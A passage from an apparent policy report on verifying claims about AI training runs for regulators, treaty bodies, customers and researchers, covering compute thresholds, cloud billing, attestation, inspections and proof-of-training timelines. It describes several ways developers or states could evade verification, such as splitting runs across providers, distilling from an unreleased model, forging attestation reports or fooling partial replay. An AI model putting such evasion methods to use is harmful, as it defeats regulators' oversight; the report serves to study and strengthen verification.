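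A formal procedure could make weak evidence look stronger than it is. A customer who hears that a regulator "admitted" a developer's evidence may conclude that the regulator confirmed the claim, or even that the model is safe. Hashes and probabilities can add to this impression, although some of the probabilities may be guesses. Luck and colleagues warn that cryptographic audits can create a "false sense of security".

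Developers might also concentrate on claims that are easy to prove. A regulator could then have excellent evidence about the training steps but little about the model's dangerous abilities, because the procedure is better suited to proving claims about training.

The main reply is that decision-makers will receive such evidence whether or not they have a procedure for assessing it. A regulator that has to write down the exact statement, the error rate and what is missing is less likely to accept a valid signature as proof of everything the developer says. It can also clearly justify refusing a test with an unknown error rate. Luck and colleagues' attack would fail at the fourth step of the procedure, because the provider saw the audit data before committing to its model.

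This reply is more convincing for regulators than for the public, who may see only the developer's announcement. A regulator could reduce the problem by avoiding the word "verified" and publishing a short statement with each decision. For the second claim in the example, the statement might read: "This output is admitted as evidence that D contains no copied passages from T. It is not evidence about reworded questions or the model's safety." The regulator could also require the developer to print the whole statement wherever it mentions the decision, and withdraw admission if the developer omits the second sentence.

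## What regulators, treaty bodies, customers and researchers could accept

How much evidence a decision-maker needs depends on who controls the machines and on what happens if it relies on a false claim. The last column of the table lists the evidence each one could obtain today.

| Decision-maker | Who controls the hardware | Cost of admitting a false claim | Evidence within reach today |
|---|---|---|---|
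| Regulator | the developer or a cloud company, often under the regulator's jurisdiction | a model escapes legal duties until the regulator finds out | the developer's reports, cloud billing records, attestations from rented machines |
| Treaty body | a state, or a developer that the state can direct | one state gains an advantage while the others hold back | inspections, interviews, whistleblowers, replay in a jointly guarded facility |
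| Customer or auditor | the provider or its cloud company | a bad purchase, or an audit that misleads others | attested inference, private tests, access by contract |
| Researchers | the team that trained the model | a misleading comparison, which later work can correct | published data and weights, certified records of small runs |

### Regulators and the EU threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The regulator relies on the developer's own figures to determine whether a model is above the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical method for checking reported computation. The US introduced a reporting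 threshold of 10^26 operations in 2023 but revoked it in January 2025, and the UK tests models by agreement with their developers.

Even with a better measurement, the question of what to count would remain. The developer in the running example reports 6.3 × 10^24 operations, but the total is 1.03 × 10^25 with the synthetic data included. Ansari cites work by Casper and colleagues, who propose seven principles for an accounting standard and warn that unclear rules create loopholes. Erben and colleagues would raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it regularly. The Act allows changes to the threshold but contains no formula for them.

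A developer can also build a very capable model while staying below the threshold. It could train a large model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to teach a smaller one that it sells. A valid proof of the smaller model's training would then show a total below 10^25. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), the computation a model uses to answer questions doesn't count toward the threshold either, although a model that works longer on each answer can often do more.

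Cloud billing records are the easiest independent check. Providers already record the type of chip and the hours used, and Ansari rates this method as deployable now. H100s running at full speed would need about 2.8 million chip-hours to perform 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, or about half that with 8-bit numbers. A developer that rented fewer than 1.4 million H100-hours in total therefore can't have crossed the 10^25 threshold on those machines.

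For a longer run, like the one in the example, the regulator would also need evidence of utilisation. H100s have built-in operation counters, but Nvidia designed these for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence if the owner is dishonest. An attested training program or a partial replay would be better. The regulator also has to ask every provider, because a developer could split its work among several. According to an analysis that Ansari cites, the training of BLOOM, an open language model, could have been disguised as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each.

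A national regulator can act on weaker technical evidence than a treaty body could, because it can demand documents from companies in its jurisdiction and reopen a decision if those documents turn out to be false. Ansari advises against laws that depend on mechanisms still being researched, since unenforceable rules damage a regulator's credibility. For now, a regulator could accept attestations and replay logs from developers that offer them, without requiring either.

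### Treaty bodies and foreign chips

States may refuse to limit their own AI development if they can't tell whether their rivals are doing the same. Under a treaty, the prover may be a government that can give orders to the developer, the data centre and its guards.

Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually verify an agreement, but that until research makes substantial progress, a state could probably evade checks based on chips or monitoring devices. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but whether they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

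Proof-of-learning has a supporting role in their plan. Secure chips would repeat some of the declared work, while power meters and other sensors would help show whether that work accounts for all the computation in the data centre. They list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial replay as an open problem.

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Physical inspection is rated "currently deployable". Proof-of-training and attested training are both rated "requires R&D", which means they are plausible but have no working prototypes.

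Some of the reasoning behind these ratings is out of date. Ansari repeats an earlier report's statement that confidential GPUs don't support workloads on more than one GPU. Verma and Drean, and Asad and Grunseid, have since trained models on eight confidential GPUs, though only within one machine. Proof-of-training also now has a working prototype, which Liu and Sharma have tested on models with up to 2 billion parameters.

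For a treaty, however, "requires R&D" may still fairly describe attested training, because a state can open its own machines and could forge their attestation reports with methods like those in *TEE.fail*.

Even an unforgeable attestation would require every party to trust the chip maker. A rival state might fear that the US government would order Nvidia to vouch for a false report, or to revoke the certificates of machines in another country. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that international verification can't depend on one firm's supply chain.

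Ansari considers a hidden flaw added during a chip's design or manufacture a more serious threat than tampering with finished chips. Such a flaw would be in every chip of a production run, while altering thousands of finished chips one at a time would be impractical. However, compromising a single machine could be enough to fake evidence for a claim about data.

Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this dependence. Chip makers could adopt open-source security designs, and inspectors could scan a chip to see whether its layout matches the published design. The parties could instead attach monitoring devices that they have all examined, which would also work with existing chips. All of these need further research or engineering.

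In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight treaty proposals and found that seven use on-site inspectors, four use cryptographic proof of training and three rerun declared work. They consider it technically sufficient to put all AI chips in monitored facilities, give inspectors permanent access, and switch off any machines whose use can't be verified. Proof of training would mainly let legitimate work continue where inspectors would otherwise have to shut it down. The comparison doesn't cover whether states would agree to such intrusive inspections.

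Finding the chips may be harder than monitoring them. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced only 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a facility, although it traced 15.7 million to an owner. That search covered only large facilities, so a determined effort would find more. Satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, which would complete a run of 10^25 operations in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation. A somewhat smaller data centre that satellites might miss could do it in a few months.

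A treaty body could accept inspectors' findings and replay results as evidence about declared runs, but it would need intelligence work and chip records to look for undeclared ones. It would also need a rule for states that refuse to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could make refusal a violation, so that nobody would have to prove what the state was hiding.

### Customers and the new outside auditors

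Customers can already buy attested computing. Amazon sells Nitro Enclaves, for example, and Tinfoil and Confidential.ai sell confidential computing on GPUs. An attestation from one of these services can identify the software. It can also identify the model's weights if the software hashes them, but it doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

*Beyond Training* rates 20 ways to monitor or control models in use and classes 15 as "currently deployable", which means only that the underlying technology is already in commercial production. It finds none of the 20 adequate against a provider with the resources of a state. The ratings are partly a matter of judgement. A second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

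Most customers face a less powerful opponent and have less to lose. A company choosing a model can write its own test questions, keep them private, and use attestation to check that the model it tested is the one it later receives. If the provider has lied, the company can switch providers or sue. For many purchases, these checks are more useful than a record of the training run.

Some customers need evidence about training, for instance because they worry about copyright claims. They could ask for an attested search of the dataset and a report linking that dataset to the model they are buying, preferably both produced on machines the developer rented and can't open. Few customers can inspect such evidence themselves, so they would probably rely on an auditor.

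Six large US companies have promised to hire outside auditors, but those auditors may never examine a claim about training. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. (*Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI, SpaceX's AI business, instead of SpaceX.) The voluntary standards include independent audits and protections against unintended access to systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

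The companies have since agreed to deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. None of these commitments mentions training data, training procedures or computation, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

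The companies could still include training claims in the auditors' contracts. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement wouldn't need zero-knowledge proofs to protect the company's secrets. It could read the training code, hash the data, compare the training log with billing records and replay some intervals of the training run. But the company chooses and pays the auditor and can limit what it sees, so the auditor should state in the published report what access it had.

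Ansari describes a four-level scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed for AI audits. Audits at the highest level are meant to detect active deception, and include short-notice inspections, hardware attestation and destructive testing of sample chips. Brundage and colleagues say that these audits are not yet feasible.

### A public leaderboard of certified runs

Researchers often compare training methods by the scores of the resulting models. The comparison is misleading if one team secretly used better data or trained on the test questions, but few reviewers can afford to repeat the training. Liu and Sharma have set up a public leaderboard for runs certified with Training Witnesses, their system for recording every step and replaying a random sample.

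To take part, a team adds a few lines to its training program, which then sends the record to the leaderboard's website during the run. The site checks the record as it arrives and signs the result at the end. It also compares hashes of the training text with known datasets, names any that match, and shows what percentage of the text it has identified.

A team can choose how much to publish. If it releases the weights but not the data, readers can still search the record for test questions that the team shouldn't have used.

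The leaderboard also accepts runs without a certificate, so a place on it doesn't mean that anyone has verified the training. Teams can certify the inputs and outputs of an evaluation, but the site doesn't check how they calculated the score. Liu and Sharma chose this rule to allow any kind of evaluation, including tests in which a model acts in a simulated environment. If the weights are public, other researchers can rerun the test, which takes little computation for a model with 2 billion parameters.

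A conference could reasonably accept these certificates as evidence that two models were trained on the same data. A skilled cheat might extract the recording program's signing keys, but other researchers would probably discover a false result when they tried to build on it and failed.

### When software-based proofs could be ready

Researchers disagree about whether cryptographic proofs will be ready in time for an international agreement. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept for sampled proofs of large training runs by about mid-2029, three years after their paper. They estimate that custom verification chips would take six to ten years, because companies would have to design, test, manufacture and certify them, then install them in whole clusters.

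The three-year estimate depends on coordinated progress on 13 open problems. The three critical ones are a faster deterministic method for attention, a way to match network traffic with the training record, and a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass. Determinism currently makes the backward pass through attention take 23 to 82 per cent longer, and the target is less than 5 per cent. The milestone for the proof is a model with at least a million parameters. Earlier systems have passed that size, but only in fixed-point arithmetic.

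Others have judged zero-knowledge proofs impractical for large training runs. Shavit suggested in 2023 that the two sides instead run their checks on a neutral cluster that both trust. Baker and colleagues estimated in 2025 that proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, whereas Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect 2 to 10 per cent more work during training.

These two figures cover different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. The higher one is for systems that prove the whole computation. The lower one covers determinism and record-keeping but excludes the proofs, which would cover only a small sample of the run. Sampling makes the design practical, but a party that needs to rule out even a single false step can't use the lower figure to show that its problem is solved.

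The higher figure may also be out of date, because FlashProve's overhead for inference is far lower. But nobody has shown a similar improvement for training.

The estimates for dedicated hardware also differ in what they include. Ansari cites Aarne and colleagues, who expect leading chip firms to take 18 months to 4 years to develop verification features for AI chips, and expect another 4 years to pass before enough of these chips are in use. The development time is similar to the three years that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues allow for their proof of concept. Once developed, software has the advantage because it can run on existing GPUs. But the stronger version of the sampled-proof design also needs auditor-owned network taps, which would have to be built and installed in every participating data centre.

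Hardware plans also depend on cooperation from the few companies that can make advanced chips. Ansari expects governments' influence over chip production to weaken between about 2032 and 2036, as more countries learn to make such chips and developers get better at training across scattered machines. If work on the hardware started in 2027 and took eight years, it would finish in 2035, which may be too late.

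Inspections could start much sooner, but states would have to let foreign inspectors into their most valuable data centres and declare where their chips are. Negotiators who want an agreement before 2029 would have to base it on inspections and replay, and could add a clause that lets proofs replace some visits once the proofs work.
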